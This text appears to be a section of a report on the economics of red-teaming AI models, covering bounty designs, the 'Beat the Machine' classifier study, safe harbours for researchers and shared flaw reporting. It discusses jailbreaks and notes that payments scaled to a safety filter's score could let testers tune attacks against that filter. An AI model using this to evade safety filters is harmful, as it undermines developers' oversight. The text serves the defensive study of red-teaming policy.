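The chance that attackers will find a flaw can change its weight considerably. Suppose a deep flaw would do ten times the damage of a shallow one, but attackers have a 10% chance of finding it in time, compared with 50% for the shallow one. The deep flaw then counts for 10 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 2 shallow ones. At that weight, the crowd and the even split are about tied. Skilled attackers with strong AI models may raise the chance of finding deep flaws faster than the chance of finding shallow ones, which would shift money towards insiders.

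### Triage costs and shared blind spots

The example so far assumes that checking reports costs nothing and that testers don't share blind spots. The table shows how the best plan changes when each assumption fails.

| Assumption | Crowd only is best if a deep flaw counts for less than | Even split is best between | Insiders only are best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 | 2.0 and 4.4 | 4.4 |
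| Triage takes half of the crowd's money | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Insiders are blind to half of the deep flaws | 2.0 | 2.0 and 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Both groups are blind to a third of the shallow flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 and 3.4 | 3.4 |

In the second row, half of the money spent on the crowd pays people to read reports, so each unit buys only half as much searching. Insiders are then the best choice even if a deep flaw is no worse than a shallow one. Spending half on reading reports is realistic, since STAR's share was about the same. But the row includes no extra cost for checking insiders' findings. A developer that can check crowd reports automatically will be closer to the first row.

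The last two rows keep each group's first unit as productive as before. In the third row, insiders find each of ten deep flaws with probability 0.4 and can't find the other ten. Their first unit finds four on average, but their second finds 2.4 instead of 3.2, so it makes sense to keep spending some money on the crowd for longer.

In the fourth row, neither group can find 20 of the shallow flaws, and each finds the other 40 more easily. With its first unit, the crowd still finds 36 shallow flaws, but with its second it finds fewer than four more, compared with 14 in the original example. A new kind of tester who found a quarter of the 20 hidden flaws would add five, more than the crowd's second unit does. Ordinary users may be such testers, since they flag problems that red-teaming exercises largely miss.

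A developer won't know the probabilities in advance and can't see these blind spots after one round of testing. It can start by giving each group a modest amount, then count the new severe flaws each finds with the latest spending. Small counts can mislead. If insiders find three new severe flaws in a month and the crowd finds one, the insiders may not be better, because two equally good groups would split four findings at least that unevenly 62% of the time. It is safer to move money gradually and leave some with each group, if only to keep measuring their results.

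### What different payments reward

A budget decides how much searching a developer can buy, while the form of payment affects which flaws people look for. Suppose n people search for the same flaw, each with probability p of finding it, and the developer pays a bounty B to the first finder. Somebody finds the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Everyone is equally likely to be first, so the expected pay per search is

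B(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n.

With ten searchers and a $1,000 bounty, this comes to $97 for a shallow flaw with p = 0.3 and $18 for a deep flaw with p = 0.02. The developer would need to pay about 5.3 times as much for the deep flaw to attract equal effort, or about 27 times as much if searching for it also took five times as long.

The premium for the deep flaw depends on the number of searchers. A lone searcher would want 15 times as much for the deep flaw as for the other one. With 100 searchers on each flaw, an extra 15% would be enough, because a crowd that large would probably find both. But each searcher could expect at most $10 from a $1,000 bounty, so few would stay for a long search.

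The next table compares this bounty with other payments, again for ten searchers.

| Payment | Expected pay per search: shallow / deep | Expected cost to the developer: shallow / deep |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to the first finder | $97 / $18 | $972 / $183 |
| $1,000 shared equally among all finders | $97 / $18 | $972 / $183 |
| $1,000 to every finder | $300 / $20 | $3,000 / $200 |
| $100 for each search, successful or not | $100 / $100 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

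A shared prize costs the same as a first-finder prize and pays searchers the same on average, but it gives later finders a reason to report. However, winners don't learn their share until the deadline, and a dishonest finder can collect three shares by entering under three names.

Paying every finder a fixed price is expensive for shallow flaws, because about three of the ten searchers will find each one. For deep flaws, it costs only 9% more than paying just the first finder. A developer could therefore pay only the first finder of an ordinary flaw and every independent finder of a severe one. This would provide the duplicate reports needed for capture-recapture at little extra cost, but the developer would have to guard against finders who pass a working attack to their friends.

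Testers paid by the hour earn the same whether they look for shallow or deep flaws, so the developer can choose the target. However, the developer pays even if the search finds nothing, and has to judge whether the tester is working well.

A bounty doesn't by itself make a hard search cheaper. Suppose each search for the deep flaw takes five hours and the searchers could earn $200 an hour elsewhere, the rate Lin and colleagues paid. Paying ten people by the hour would cost $10,000. To give each searcher the same $1,000 on average through a prize for the first finder, the developer would need to offer about $54,700. It would pay that prize 18% of the time, or $10,000 on average. The bounty saves money only if people accept less than they could earn elsewhere, as many bounty hunters do. But Sridhar and Ng found that higher bounties bring few extra reports, so these formulas are a better guide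 to where hunters will look than to how many will take part.

A novelty bonus pays more for a new kind of attack than for a variant, which discourages contestants from reusing one attack but requires extra checking. If each variant earned half as much as the one before, the 63 near-identical attacks from one Gray Swan contestant would together have earned less than twice the first payment.

A retainer is a regular fee for testers who have already shown they can find flaws. Retainers suit failures that take a long time to learn to find, such as universal jailbreaks, because testers earn money while learning. A retainer may also make a tester less eager to search, so a smaller retainer plus bounties seems better than either alone. No trial has compared these types of payment on the same AI model, and the arguments for shared prizes and retainers are still mostly theoretical.

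### Paying for a model's confident mistakes

One experiment varied payments to steer people towards unexpected failures. In *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to fool two programs that classify web pages. One detected hate speech and the other adult content, so that advertisers could keep their ads off such pages.

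Checking pages at random is a slow way to find what such a program misses. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the program is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Companies therefore usually check the pages about which the program is least certain. This finds more mistakes, but mostly ones the company could have anticipated, and it tends to miss those the program makes with confidence.

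Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them one cent for every five web addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the program got wrong. Trusted reviewers decided what each page really contained. The researchers had to redesign the task several times:

- At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. The researchers began to show the program's verdict immediately.
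- Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the program had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some cheated by entering random pages and insisting that the program was wrong. The researchers split the task in two, one for each kind of mistake, and could then reject many irrelevant entries automatically.
- Finally, they scaled the bonus to the program's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents if the program was almost certain and wrong, and less if it had been unsure.

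With the final design, 27% of the pages workers submitted for hate speech exposed a mistake, compared with 9% of the pages in an ordinary check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the mistakes workers found were severe, meaning the program had been fully confident that an offensive page was harmless, while the ordinary check mostly found pages the program had only narrowly misjudged.

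The percentages probably overstate the workers' efficiency. Workers could see how the program classified a page before submitting it, so they could discard failed attempts, and nobody counted the time those took. The difference in the kinds of mistakes found is more convincing. Attenberg and colleagues trained new classifiers on the mistakes from each method and found that a classifier trained on one set did poorly on the other. The mistakes the workers found also had enough in common for a classifier to learn from them, so they weren't isolated oddities.

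*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later gave workers more direction. Its method extracts simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then asks workers to find exceptions. An AI developer could divide the work the same way, with insiders describing where a safeguard seems strongest and a crowd looking for failures there.

Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had applied payments like Attenberg's to people who red-team generative AI. The closest equivalent would be to pay most for harmful conversations that a safety filter scores as harmless. That would reward attacks the developer didn't expect and pay little for ones the filter nearly caught. However, a tester could work out the filter's score from the size of the payment and use it to improve the next attack. A developer might accept that from vetted testers,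 but paying this way in a public bounty would also help attackers.

### Legal protection as part of the reward

For some testers, the risk of punishment matters more than the size of the bounty. In the earlier example, a hunter could expect $18 from a search for a deep flaw. If the search carries a 1% chance of losing an account worth $2,000 to the hunter, the expected loss is $20, so the search isn't worth doing. Removing that risk would help as much as doubling the bounty.

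*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

Longpre and colleagues say fear of suspension also affects what people study. Some researchers choose milder attacks, or work on models they can download and run themselves. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already did such research, so it can't show how common the problem was and leaves out anyone too worried to start.

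They propose two commitments a company could make to researchers who follow its disclosure policy. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them. In the United States, it would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access, and under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts, with an independent appeal if the company suspends one by mistake.

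In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, and stop and report at once if they found private data. They would also keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, which wouldn't cover crimes in any case. Some testing can be criminal, since producing certain images is illegal whatever the purpose.

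Several companies already protected security research in 2024, but they generally did not protect attempts to make models produce forbidden content. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object to this most strongly, because a researcher whose findings embarrass the company would depend on its goodwill. OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

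The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because a researcher's requests for dangerous information look the same as a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys. This would stop the company from choosing its critics, but the approving organisations would take on the vetting work and the blame, and might respond by approving only well-known people.

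### One report for several developers

A bounty rewards people for telling one company about a flaw, even if the same attack works on its competitors' models. If an attack affects five companies equally, each gets a fifth of the total benefit from finding it. Each will therefore offer too little, or several will pay separately for the same discovery.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for how outsiders should report flaws. Outsiders would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also estimate how often the bad answer appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected, and to the public after a delay. Developers would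 promise legal protection and pay "flaw bounties" that cover safety as well as security. According to Columbia University's Knight Institute, the policy recommendations would require companies to offer safe harbours.

A standard form could lower the cost of triage, and that cost had a large effect in the worked example. Requiring an estimate of how often a failure occurs would have ruled out most of the single jailbreaks that overwhelmed the judges at DEF CON 2024. But a language model can fill in a form convincingly, and the curl project's experience suggests that people will submit forms completed this way. The form therefore saves work only if the recipient can rerun the test automatically.

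*FLARE-AI* (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that people had to submit the same flaw on many different forms, while recipients didn't get the information they needed for triage. The researchers built a website that produces one machine-readable report. Carnegie Mellon University, whose Software Engineering Institute coordinates reports of software flaws, says the report can go to recipients including government agencies, incident databases and developers. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the site was still a demonstration when it opened in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

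Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade reports and pay for them. Developers would fund the bounties together, which would keep each one from offering too little. The clearinghouse would notify all the affected companies at once, give them time to respond, and publish figures on how severe the jailbreaks were and how long fixes took. The details could be contentious. For example, a company with a robust model might object to paying for flaws that mostly affect its competitors.

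### Why developers keep control

Developers have reasons to restrict who tests their models and what testers may publish. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, say that intellectual property and legal constraints can make it impractical to use outsiders at all. They also warn that a newly exposed jailbreak can help people misuse a model before the developer has blocked it. Sharing a report more widely increases that danger. If ten organisations receive it and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one will is about 18%.

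This is a good argument for delaying disclosure, but a weak one for forbidding it permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's agreement for its biological and chemical weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after they are resolved. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. These terms seem reasonable, although "after a fix" is harder to define for a jailbreak than for a software bug, and a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct a method from a general description.

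Companies also have self-interested reasons. A record of a known danger could help someone sue the company for negligence, and a successful jailbreak is bad publicity. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may contribute to such silence, though they accept that an understaffed safety team could also explain it.

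Anthropic has tried a more open approach for cyberattacks. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it set up a channel for anyone to report a cyber jailbreak of that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biological weapons bounty to outside pressure, because the cyber risks don't seem less severe. Another possible reason is that a leaked cyber jailbreak helps attackers exploit software flaws, which can be patched faster than people can be protected against a new pathogen.

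The two channels differ in subject as well as in pay and secrecy, so comparing their results wouldn't show which terms attract better reports. Anthropic could find out by letting researchers in the cyber channel choose between a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement and unpaid work they are free to publish. If the most skilled researchers chose to publish, a larger bounty would be an expensive way to get them to accept the agreement.
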